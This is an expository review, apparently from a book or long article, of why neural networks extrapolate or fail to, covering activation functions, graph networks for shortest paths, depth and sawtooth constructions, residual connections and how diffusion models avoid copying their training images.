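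Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues generalizes this, again for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the target is linear and the training inputs come from a distribution that covers a connected region meeting every ray from the origin, such as a box around the origin. Then, as the number of examples grows, the network's predictions converge to the correct linear function at any distance from the data. A related lemma shows that for inputs with d coordinates, 2d examples are enough if they consist of d inputs at right angles to one another and their negatives. When the researchers computed the infinitely wide network's predictions exactly from such examples, the test error was zero to machine precision.

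Ordinary networks behaved similarly. Their errors outside the training range were small when the data covered all directions, and much larger when one coordinate was fixed at 0.1 or some coordinates were always positive. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Some combinations of features are missing, so a network may extrapolate to them incorrectly. Under the theorem, successful extrapolation therefore depends on the training data as well as the activation function.

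### Matching the activation function to the target

Xu and colleagues also trained networks with tanh, cosine and quadratic activation functions. Each did well outside its training range when the activation function resembled the target and generally failed when it didn't. There were further conditions:

- **Tanh** networks extrapolated a tanh target only if the training range was wide enough. Kumar's tanh network failed on settlement probably for a similar reason, since two years of data showed little of the levelling off.
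- **Quadratic** networks extrapolated a quadratic target with two layers but not with four. Each hidden layer squares its totals, so three hidden layers can produce terms up to x⁸.
- **Cosine** networks were hard to train. The researchers used targets with only one or two inputs, and reported only networks that had fitted the training data reasonably well.

The cosine networks were trained on inputs between −100 and 100 and tested on inputs up to 200. Their success on this test is the closest measured counterpart to the sine column in the table above, but the result excludes the runs in which training failed.

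### Building a minimum into the network

Graph neural networks can solve complicated problems on inputs much larger than any in training, which is puzzling if networks extrapolate only functions that resemble their activation functions. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. The network stores a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds. In each round, a small network shared by all edges processes the numbers from each of the node's neighbours, and a fixed operation, usually addition, combines the results.

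Xu and colleagues explain the success with shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds them by repeating one update:

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u)

Suppose town B is 3 km from the start and town C is 5 km. Town D has a 4 km road to B and a 1 km road to C. The route to D through B is 3 + 4 = 7 km and the one through C is 5 + 1 = 6 km, so the update sets D's distance to 6 km.

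A graph network that combines values from each node's neighbours by taking the minimum has this step built in. Its small network only has to learn to add two numbers, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions such as addition. If every road is 100 times longer, the sums are 700 and 600, and the minimum is still correct.

If the graph network adds the neighbours' results instead, the same small network gives D a distance of 13 km. The network now has to recover the smaller number from a total. ReLU units can compare two separate numbers, since min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b), but here they receive only the sum. Recovering the minimum from the sum for any number of neighbours takes a complicated non-linear function, which a ReLU network can approximate within its training range but is unlikely to extend correctly beyond it.

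In the experiments, training graphs had 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5. Test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes, and in the harder version their edge lengths went up to 10. Networks that took minimums extrapolated well, while networks that added did not. The choice between taking minimums and adding made much less difference within the training range. Errors were also larger when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

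No shortest path in training or testing had more than three edges, which matched the networks' three rounds of updates. The networks handled larger graphs and longer edges than those in training, but they were not tested on routes with more steps.

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that when a network with minimums built in is trained on suitable graphs, with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, the weights that give the lowest possible loss carry out the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm. The proof does not guarantee that gradient descent will find those weights.

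### Activation functions that repeat

A periodic activation function is the natural choice for a periodic target. Researchers have tried sine units for decades, but these units are difficult to train because the error has many local minima. Suppose a model sin(ωx) is trained to match sin x between −5π and 5π by adjusting only ω. The mean squared error is 0 at ω = 1, rises to about 1.2 near ω = 1.3 and falls to about 0.9 near ω = 1.5. Starting from ω = 1.4, gradient descent moves away from ω = 1 and stops near 1.5.

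In 2020, Ziyin and colleagues proposed a compromise called Snake:

Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a

Snake never decreases, which makes it easier to train, but it has a regular ripple. Two Snake units can also produce a pure wave. With a = 1,

Snake(x) − Snake(x + π/2) = −π/2 − cos 2x

since the straight parts cancel. The paper proves that a wide enough Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous periodic function over the whole number line, not just a bounded region. Like the universal approximation theorem, though, the result doesn't show that training will find the right weights.

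In its experiments, a Snake network trained on sin x continued the wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. On weekly temperatures from a Japanese island, the Snake network learned the yearly cycle, while ReLU and tanh networks failed to make a meaningful forecast. Snake also did about as well as ReLU on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Later tests were much less encouraging. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that Snake and other periodic activation functions "consistently fail at periodic extrapolation", whether or not training could adjust the frequency. The Snake networks tended to raise their frequencies and then connect the training points with the nearly straight parts of the curve. In the simplest test, a single Snake unit, starting with a between 0.7 and 1.3, had to learn a curve produced by another Snake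 unit with a = 1. Most runs stopped at a nearby local minimum, and only a small fraction found a = 1.

Trying many periods worked best. Belcak and Wattenhofer trained a population of small networks, each with its own candidate period p, and gave each network the remainder of x after division by p. They kept the candidates that fitted best and varied them. These networks used ordinary ReLU units for the repeating part, because taking the remainder already brings every new x back into the training range.

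Sine units have a clearer advantage when the task is periodic and the inputs stay in the training range. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) trained two-layer networks to add numbers and return the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Sine networks needed fewer examples than ReLU networks and reached the same accuracy with far fewer units.

In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) looked for a remedy that needs no periodic unit. They proved that a tanh or sigmoid network approaches its final constant exponentially fast. They argue that physical laws extrapolate better because the laws can produce more varied behaviour, a variety they measure by the differential equations that a model's building blocks satisfy. To add variety, they combined sigmoid networks of different depths into one model.

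Outside the training data, the combined model's mean squared error on a sine wave was 0.082, compared with 1.172 for a standard network. Always answering 0 would give an error of 0.5 over a full period. The combined model also did better on a quadratic target, but on a tanh target its error was about four times the standard network's. The improvement on the sine can't continue indefinitely, because the paper's theorem implies that each of the sigmoid networks levels off, so their sum must too.

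### Changing the input instead

An engineer can also keep the activation function and transform the input instead. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* tests this with two identical tanh networks, each with five hidden layers of 256 units, trained on sin x between −π and π and tested between π and 3π. Outside the training range, the error was 155.9% for the network that received x and 0.3% for the one that received sin x and cos x. Both had errors of about 0.3% inside the training range, so testing them only on that range would not have revealed the difference.

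The data alone could hardly have settled which input was right. The polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

differs from sin x by at most 0.007 between −π and π. At 2π it is about 11.9, while sin x is 0. Had the polynomial been the true function, the network with sin x and cos x as inputs would have been wrong by 99.8%.

Choosing good inputs does not always enable a network to extrapolate. In the study, models predicted how long planets take to orbit their stars, with 1,881 planets close to their stars for training and 481 more distant ones for testing. Kepler's third law makes the period a product of powers of the distance and the star's mass, so the law becomes linear when all the quantities are expressed as logarithms. With logarithms as inputs, a plain linear model had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets. A neural network with the same inputs had an error of 60.9%,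 not much better than the 79.0% it had without them. Sine and cosine bring distant inputs back into the range of the training inputs, but logarithms leave them outside it, where the predictions depend on the shape of the function built into the network.

Partly correct inputs can also mislead. On a related periodic task, inputs with a frequency 10% too low gave a lower error than the exact inputs inside the training range, but outside it their error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact inputs and 0.554 for the raw ones. When the target depended jointly on four repeating coordinates, giving the network correct inputs for only some of them produced worse results than giving it raw inputs for all four.

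### Two conditions for success

Rocha and colleagues propose two conditions, representability and observability, that account for many of these results. Representability means that the architecture can compute the true function exactly. Observability means that the training data show enough of the function to identify it.

A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and if the data include inputs on each side of zero, it learns the bend and both slopes. It is then correct at any distance from the data. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three of them, they don't determine where the other 47 are. It cannot represent x² exactly, because no finite set of straight pieces reproduces a curve. More data reduce the error inside the training range but don't remove this limit.

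An activation function of roughly the right kind isn't enough either. The paper trains networks on sin(x² + y²), whose waves get closer together with distance from the origin. A sine network was among the best at fitting the training data, with a loss between 6 and over 100 times lower than a ReLU network's. But it was among the worst at extrapolating to greater distances, where its error was 1.1 to 1.3 on a function whose values stay between −1 and 1.

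The two conditions don't guarantee success, because training also has to find the right function. Guo, He and Morel's network of six ReLU units met both conditions for the target 2x + 1, but a unit that had stayed off during training turned on outside the data's range and bent the line. Rocha and colleagues discuss such training failures separately, but their explanation of success assumes that the network has no unwanted bends beyond the data.

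They also go too far in saying that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes the true mechanism exactly. That is convincing for predictions arbitrarily far from the training data, but an approximation can still be useful at shorter distances. Their own GELU network followed x² reasonably well out to 6, twice the training range.

### Does a well-chosen activation function smuggle in the answer?

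A sceptic can say that these networks extrapolate only because somebody already knew the answer. A network with sine units continues a sine wave because a person gave it sine waves. The sceptic's best example is an experiment by Xu and colleagues on bodies moving under gravity. A graph network given positions, masses and velocities extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. It did much better when it was also given, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one multiplied by the displacement between them and divided by the cube of the distance, which is Newton's law of gravitation apart from a constant.

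In response to a similar objection to hand-designed rules, Rocha and colleagues argue that ordinary networks need an inductive bias too, since the data alone never determine which function to learn. ReLU is no more neutral than sine, because using it means assuming that the function eventually continues in a straight line. People notice this assumption less because ReLU is the usual choice.

Every network assumes something, as the reply says, but that doesn't show that a network discovered the rule it was given. How much we can credit to the network depends on how much it had left to learn, which was very little in the gravity experiment. In the shortest-path experiment, the designers supplied the minimum operation and the network had to learn the addition. In the planet experiment, logarithms supplied only the general form of the law, and the linear model estimated the powers as 1.493 and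 −0.493, close to Kepler's 1.5 and −0.5.

The form in which a network is given the correct answer also matters. Kumar trained a tanh network on a swinging object that gradually comes to rest, and added a penalty for breaking the correct equation of motion at 30 moments between 0 and 1 second. The network was accurate up to 1 second, then drifted, and had lost the oscillation by 2 seconds. The equation served only as extra training targets within the first second, so outside that interval the tanh units again determined the prediction.

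Engineers who don't know the right assumption can sometimes use data to choose it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* compares two ways of choosing among four kinds of input for a sine target. Cross-validation, which holds out random parts of the training range, selected sine and cosine in 81.3% of 300 trials and a set of polynomials in the rest. Validation on a strip just beyond the training range selected sine and cosine every time. The second method needs some data from beyond that range, and the right inputs must already be among the candidates.

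## What do depth and residual connections add?

The activation function sets the shape of a single unit's response. Depth lets a network apply units to the outputs of other units. A deep network that repeats a simple step ten times can compute a function that a single layer would need fifty times as many units to match.

### A thousand bends from twenty units

Take a network with two ReLU units:

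T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 0.5, the output rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes on to 1, it falls back to 0. The graph is one tooth made of two straight pieces. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, fed the output of this network into another copy of it. The first copy's output goes up to 1 and back down, so the second copy runs through its whole tooth twice, which gives two teeth and four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number again. Ten copies use 20 units and give 512 teeth with 1,024 straight pieces. (Telgarsky's version has a third ReLU around each copy, which changes nothing for inputs between 0 and 1.)

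A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 ReLU units to produce the same sawtooth, because each unit adds at most one bend and the sawtooth has 1,023 bends between 0 and 1. In general, adding a function with *a* linear pieces to one with *b* pieces gives at most *a* + *b* pieces, while applying one to the output of the other can give *a* × *b*.

Allowing the shallow network to approximate the function doesn't help it much. Suppose 1,024 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1,023/1,024 are labelled 0 and 1 in turn, and an output of at least 0.5 counts as a 1. The ten copies label every point correctly. Telgarsky proved that a function with t straight pieces must mislabel at least a fraction (n − 4t)/(3n) of n such points. A layer of 100 units gives at most 101 pieces, so the shallow network mislabels at least 20% of the points. The copies are identical, so a network that shares weights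 between layers needs to store only one of them.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result to any number of layers. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to within an average error of 1/64. The theorem shows that depth saves units only when k is large. For k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem rules out shallower networks only up to 1,024 units. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and the theorem rules out shallower networks with up to about a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a version in which the number of layers grows with k² instead of k³.

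Depth also helps networks approximate less extreme functions. *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth* (Bresler and Nagaraj, 2020) constructs, for each number of layers D, a class of functions that networks with D layers approximate at a strictly better rate than networks with fewer layers.

The benefit of depth depends on how we measure a network's size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the size of the weights instead of the number of units, using a norm defined for whole functions. The ten-copy sawtooth has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024 everywhere, and its norm is at least 1,023 × 1,024, or about a million, at any depth. By this measure, depth brings little or no benefit. Telgarsky had already warned in 2015 that an analysis based on steepness could "inadvertently erase the benefits of depth". Depth still saves memory, because the number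 of units determines how much memory a network takes up, but the sawtooth's steepness makes it hard to learn.

### Does training find such functions?

At x = 0.3, the ten-copy network returns 0.8. If the two weights in every copy shrink by half a percent, from 2 and −4 to 1.99 and −3.98, the output falls to 0.31. Gradient descent would have to find weights accurate to a small fraction of a percent, on an error surface whose slope keeps changing direction.

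In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and most of its linear pieces disappeared. They then asked how many pieces ordinary networks have. The number can grow exponentially with depth, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) had shown, but it is only one if all the weights are zero.

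Hanin and Rolnick proved that for networks with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth. A unit bends the output where its total crosses zero. With random weights, that total doesn't cross zero many times along the segment, even in a late layer, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of bends instead of multiplying the bends from earlier layers.

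They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95% to 98%, and counted the pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the number of pieces was very close to the number of units. During training it dipped slightly and then recovered, staying near that value throughout. A network with three layers of 64 units would thus have about 200 pieces along such a line, while the simplest upper bound is 2^192.

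MNIST is an easy task, so the networks may not have needed more pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, therefore tried tasks that required memorization, which should push the number of pieces as high as possible. The number still stayed close to that of networks with random weights, which is at most about N^d for N units and d inputs, regardless of depth. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that shallow networks have slightly more pieces than deep ones. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes later work in which the density of pieces fell as networks were trained by trial and error.

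So the success of trained networks doesn't seem to come from an enormous number of pieces. Depth could still matter, because two networks with the same number of pieces can place them very differently. In a single layer, each unit bends the output along one straight boundary across the whole input space, whereas in a deep network, where a later layer bends the output depends on what earlier layers computed.

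### Functions of functions

Depth could help on real data because many targets are compositions of functions. For example, the parity network of Courtois and colleagues computes whether 128 bits contain an odd or even number of ones by applying exclusive or 127 times, each time to two bits.

Tomaso Poggio, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and co-authors calculated in 2017 how much this structure can reduce the number of units a network needs. To approximate a general function of n inputs to within ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/r) units, where r is the number of derivatives the function has. If the function is a tree of two-input functions, a deep network with the same tree structure needs on the order of (n − 1)·ε^(−2/r) units, because it can approximate each small function separately. For n = 8, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the shallow network needs 100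 million units and the deep one needs 700.

The figure for the shallow network applies to the worst functions of eight inputs, and some tree-structured functions are far easier. For example, a single weighted sum can add eight numbers. The deep network also needs a tree that matches the function's. Like the sawtooth example, the result is about what a network can represent, not how many examples it needs to learn the function.

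Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and co-authors studied how many training examples a network needs, using an artificial task called the random hierarchy model. Each example starts as a class label. A random rule replaces the label with a pair of symbols, more rules replace each of those symbols with another pair, and so on. The network receives only the final string and has to identify the class. Several pairs can stand for the same symbol, just as two photographs can show the same car with different wheels.

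Suppose there are eight classes, eight possible pairs for each symbol and three rounds of replacement. Each string then has eight symbols, and there are 8 × 8^(1+2+4) = 8^8 possible strings, or about 16.8 million. Cagnetta and co-authors found that deep convolutional networks need roughly as many examples as the number of classes times m^L, where m is the number of pairs per symbol and L is the number of rounds. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples that grew in proportion to the number of possible strings. With a fourth round, deep networks need only about 33,000 examples, while the number of possible strings rises to 2.8 × 10^14.

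The network needs fewer examples because it learns which pairs are interchangeable. Within any class, two pairs that stand for the same symbol occur equally often. Once the network has seen enough examples to detect this, it can represent both pairs the same way, and the remaining problem has one fewer round.

If each symbol is encoded as eight bits with a single 1, no string is a weighted average of other strings, so every new string is outside the convex hull of the training strings. A deep network trained on 4,096 strings can classify millions of new ones. However, each of the 64 possible pairs of symbols occurs about 64 times at each position in the training strings, so the network is extrapolating to new combinations of familiar pairs.

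The researchers built the task to be hierarchical. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) also suggests that deep networks suit layered structure because they build increasingly abstract representations. That explanation is plausible for photographs and text, but the theorems above don't show that real data have the required structure.

### Why deeper plain networks got worse

Depth is useful, but for a time adding layers raised the error instead of lowering it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (Kaiming He et al., 2015) compared plain networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network had higher error on validation images. It also had higher training error throughout training, so overfitting doesn't explain the result.

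A lack of capacity can't explain this. As *Primal-dual residual networks* (2018) points out, the deeper network could copy the shallower one's weights and have its extra layers pass their input on unchanged. Some choice of weights would therefore have given the deeper network an equally low training error, but training didn't find it.

With residual connections, the deeper network did better instead of worse. The 34-layer residual network had considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one, and its validation error was 2.8 percentage points lower. The connections added no weights. A residual block computes x + F(x), so by default it leaves its input unchanged, whereas a plain layer has to learn to do so.

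A chain of layers that each take in and output a single number shows why residual connections can help training. Suppose each layer's function F multiplies its input by 0.1. Ten plain layers multiply the input by 0.1^10, or one ten-billionth. A change in the first layer then barely affects the output, so gradient descent barely changes that layer. A residual block adds its input to F's output, so ten blocks multiply the input by 1.1^10, or about 2.59, and gradient descent can still change the first block.

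In practice, careful starting weights and normalization keep plain networks from collapsing so drastically. Kaiming He and his co-authors used batch normalization in their plain networks, so they doubted that vanishing signals made the deep ones hard to train. They conjectured instead that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly.

### One network or many paths?

A residual network offers each signal a choice at every block, either through F or around it. With n blocks there are 2^n paths from input to output. In the chain of ten blocks, multiplying out (1 + 0.1)^10 gives the contribution of each path length:

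| Blocks on the path | Number of paths | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 4 to 10 | 848 | 0.02 |

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied a network with 54 blocks and 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. More than 95% of its paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient that reached the input along a path shrank exponentially with the path's length, and most of the total gradient came from shorter paths, only 10 to 34 layers deep.

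They also deleted blocks from the trained residual network. Removing a single block hardly changed the error, except at the few blocks that shrink the image. Removing any layer from a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks left the residual network with about a thousandth of its paths, but its error was still only around 20%. The error also rose gradually as they swapped more blocks.

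Veit and colleagues concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined, and that residual connections supply short paths rather than making long ones trainable. The gradient measurements support the second conclusion well. The deletion results can be explained more simply, without an ensemble, because each block makes only a small correction to a running total. In the chain above, removing one block lowers the output from 2.59 to 2.36.

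The description in terms of paths is also inexact when F is not linear. Two blocks compute x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)), and the last term doesn't split into F₂(x) + F₂(F₁(x)). Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, replaced the analogy with a formula. If each block computes x + λF(x), a series of blocks computes

x + λ·ΣFᵢ(x) + λ²·ΣFⱼ′(x)Fᵢ(x) + …

where the second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j, and Fⱼ′ is the derivative of Fⱼ. The first sum is an ensemble of n one-block models, and the second combines blocks in pairs. The formula is a Taylor series, so it strictly requires smooth blocks and describes the network best when λ is small.

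The formula helps explain why very deep residual networks have needed normalization. The number of terms grows as 2^n, so the output can explode. If every F returned its input unchanged, ten blocks would multiply the input by 1,024 and a hundred by about 10^30. With λ = 1/n, the factor would stay below 2.72 at any depth. Dherin and Munn trained networks with thousands of layers this way, without normalization. Test accuracy was higher with λ near 1/√n, and they recommend tuning λ around that value.

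### Easier training or a different preference?

Veit and colleagues' findings are about how easily a network trains. Residual connections might also change which function the network learns among those that fit the data equally well.

Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, showed that some residual and plain networks can compute exactly the same functions. They removed batch normalization and let each residual connection skip only one layer, with the input added before the ReLU. For a single unit, the block then computes

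max(0, x + wx + b) = max(0, (1 + w)x + b)

which is an ordinary unit with the weight 1 + w. Every such residual network is therefore a plain network with different numbers, and the reverse is also true. Yet the two kinds performed differently on CIFAR-10:

| Layers | Test error, plain | Test error, residual |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| 44 | 22.1% | 11.8% |

The difference arises because plain weights start near 0, while the equivalent weights in a residual network start near 1. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also pulls the plain weights towards 0 and the residual network's equivalent weights towards 1. Yu and Tomasi proved that if the starting weights and the penalty match, the networks remain identical throughout training.

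Residual connections also affect what a network learns, not just how fast it trains. Suppose a network has to copy two numbers, p and q, and q is 0 in every training example. Training then never changes w, the weight on q. If w starts at 0.01, a plain layer returns 0.05 for q = 5, whereas a residual layer returns 5.05. Both layers can represent both answers, and both fit the training data perfectly. The training data don't determine the output when q isn't 0, so the residual connection makes the difference by copying the input by default.

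Yu and Tomasi suggest that residual networks do better on new data because noise in their weights affects the output less. They measured this stability in full-sized networks too and found it far higher in the residual ones, but its link to test error is a conjecture.

Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, argue that residual networks also compute different functions. Their blocks add the input after the activation function. For example, the block x + max(0, x) has slope 1 for negative inputs and slope 2 for positive ones. A plain layer with one ReLU unit can't match this because its output is always flat on one side, but a layer with two units can, by computing 2·max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand prove that a plain network of the same width and depth can't in general reproduce a residual one, and they construct a plain network twice as wide that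 can. This doesn't contradict Yu and Tomasi, whose blocks add the input at a different point.

A larger or different set of functions isn't necessarily better. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand tested whether the difference helps, in a comparison designed to keep ease of training from affecting the result. They took a trained plain network with 23 layers and 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and continued training it with a penalty that pushed activation functions towards straight lines, which lowers the effective depth. In one version, whole layers became linear together, so all paths stayed equal in length. In the other, individual channels (groups of units that share a filter) could become linear separately, which left a mixture of short and long paths, as in a residual network.

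At the same average depth, the two versions were equally accurate when paths averaged at least 12 non-linear units. Below 12, the version with mixed path lengths was more accurate, and its lead grew as the networks became shallower.

The comparison is partly unfair because the version with separate channels had more options, since it could also have made whole layers linear if that had been best. It also had 7,786 extra adjustable slopes, but these were only 0.03% of the total, and further experiments suggested they made no difference. A second test partly answers the objection about options. It started from a 56-layer residual network, which has mixed path lengths either way, and the gap almost vanished except at very low depth. This supports the researchers' view that mixed lengths are what helps. Still, they reshaped networks that were already trained, and networks trained from scratch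 might behave differently.

Earlier attempts to repair plain networks suggest the same thing. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand describe work that corrected the known numerical problems but still left 101-layer plain networks more than one percentage point behind on ImageNet. They acknowledge that problems introduced by the repairs could explain such a gap.

Theoretical limits on overfitting don't settle what depth and residual connections add. *Why ResNet Works?* (He, Liu and Tao, 2019) derives the same upper bound on the complexity of the available functions with and without residual connections, if the number of weight matrices and non-linear functions is the same. Two sets of functions can still differ when they share an upper bound. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (Huang, Sun and Wu, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test error for residual networks with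 scaled blocks and bounded weights. The bound's main term doesn't depend on the number of layers, and it halves when the training data quadruple. This helps explain why extra layers need not cause overfitting, but it doesn't show that residual networks outperform plain ones.

### A preference for few directions

The bottleneck rank of a function is, roughly, the smallest k for which the output can be computed from just k numbers derived from the input. A function that depends on p and q only through their sum has bottleneck rank 1. Arthur Jacot showed that deep plain networks with weight decay favour a low bottleneck rank. Most of their layers only carry the k numbers forward, and carrying each number requires some weight in every layer, which weight decay penalises.

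Boix-Adsera (2025) proved in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* that the preference for carrying fewer numbers persists in residual networks, even though residual connections carry numbers forward without using any weights. The network's first and last layers have no residual connections, so each extra number still needs nonzero weights there.

The proof begins with networks without activation functions, which multiply their input by a matrix. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input in separate directions, and its rank is the number of directions that aren't zero. In an infinitely deep residual network with two layers per block, the smallest cost of a direction with singular value σ is

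σ if σ ≤ λ, and λ·(1 + ln(σ/λ)) if σ > λ

where λ is the price of weights inside the blocks relative to those at the entrance and exit. With λ = 0.01, one direction with σ = 2 costs 0.063, and two directions with σ = 1 cost 0.112 together. The network therefore prefers to use one strong direction. With λ = 10, both options cost 2.

This preference for low rank can fill in missing data. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs. The input (1, 0) should give (1, 1), and (0, 1) should give 1 as its first output, but its second output is missing from the data. In a single linear layer, weight decay shrinks the weight for the missing value to zero, so the prediction is 0. The deep residual network fits the data with the lowest-rank matrix possible, which has 1 in every position, so the prediction is 1. Two plain linear layers with weight decay would also give 1. In this example, the preference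 comes from depth, and the residual connections only preserve it.

Boix-Adsera extends the result to ReLU networks when λ is very small. The extension describes the network that fits the data with the lowest weight-decay penalty, and Boix-Adsera notes that training may not find that network. Without weight decay, the preference may be different.

### Fitting anything with two blocks

Depth alone can also give a network enough capacity to fit its training data exactly. In *Universal interpolation for deep residual self-attention networks*, Marcotte and Bruna (2026) studied networks built only from self-attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. They drew the weights of two residual blocks at random and froze them. For almost any set of N input sequences and N output sequences of the same length, some series of these two blocks maps every input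 exactly to its output. Only the order, signs and strengths with which the network applies the blocks depend on the data.

Language models usually use causal attention, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Marcotte and Bruna proved that, for these networks, such exact fitting is impossible in general once there are more sequences than values representing each token. It remains possible within groups of datasets whose first tokens are related in the same way. Among the earlier results they list for residual networks with ReLU units, Domènec Ruiz-Balet and Enrique Zuazua showed that a continuous version needs only one active hidden unit at a time to fit any finite set of distinct points in two or more dimensions.

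"Universal interpolation" here means exact fitting, so the theorem describes the network's capacity, not its behavior on new inputs. Applying it to N + 1 sequences shows that the two frozen blocks can fit the first N examples exactly and return almost any output for the next one.

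## Why do image generators produce pictures that are not in their training set?

Diffusion models are a widely used kind of image generator. A diffusion model that found the best possible solution to its training task would be useless because it would only reproduce its training images, whereas a classifier that fits its training data exactly can still do well on new photographs. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a noticeable share of their training data. But diffusion models also produce many pictures that are clearly new, so something must prevent them from reaching that solution.

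### How a diffusion model makes a picture

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to the training images, in amounts from barely visible to overwhelming. They train a network, called the denoiser, to recover the clean image from the noisy one, with squared error as the loss. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the output with the lowest expected error is the average of the possible originals, each weighted by its probability.

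Generation starts from pure noise. The denoiser's first estimate is a blur, so the program moves the image only part of the way towards it and then applies the denoiser again. If the noise level falls from σ to σ′ in one step, the noisy image y becomes

D + (σ′/σ)·(y − D)

where D is the denoiser's output for y. (Some versions also add a little fresh noise at each step.) Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, explain why this works. For the ideal denoiser, (D − y)/σ² is the direction in which the log-probability of noisy images rises fastest. Researchers call this quantity the score.

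### The perfect denoiser copies

Suppose an image has only one pixel and the training set contains two images, black (−1) and white (+1). A noisy pixel y is one of these values plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The odds of white against black are

exp(−(y − 1)²/2σ²) / exp(−(y + 1)²/2σ²) = exp(2y/σ²)

Averaging +1 and −1 with these odds gives the ideal denoiser:

D(y) = tanh(y/σ²)

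If generation starts at y = 1 with σ = 2, and each step halves the noise, the pixel changes as follows:

| Noise level σ | Noisy pixel y | Ideal denoiser's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

From there each step halves the remaining distance to 1, so the pixel ends up white. A pixel that starts at −1 ends up black in the same way. Every starting value except exactly 0 leads to one of the two training images.

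With N training images x₁ to x_N of any size, the ideal denoiser is

D(y) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

and the weights sum to 1. As the noisy image approaches one training image, that image's weight grows, which pulls the noisy image closer still. This is example-weighted prediction with a Gaussian kernel, and no path kernel is needed to see it. In the end one training image has all the weight.

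New pictures must therefore come from whatever keeps the network from reaching this solution, but most obstacles would not lead to good pictures. Suppose the denoiser can only multiply y by a number. The best such number is 1/(1 + σ²). With small steps, the start that led to white above would then end at about 0.45. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) proves that a linear denoiser generates a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so about two thirds of the generated pixels would be some shade of grey, and nearly every image would be new but wrong.

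### Denoising one window at a time

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, identify two constraints that lead to much better pictures. Both come from convolution, in which a network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. The first is locality, which means the denoised value of a pixel depends only on the pixels in a window around it. The second is equivariance, which means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

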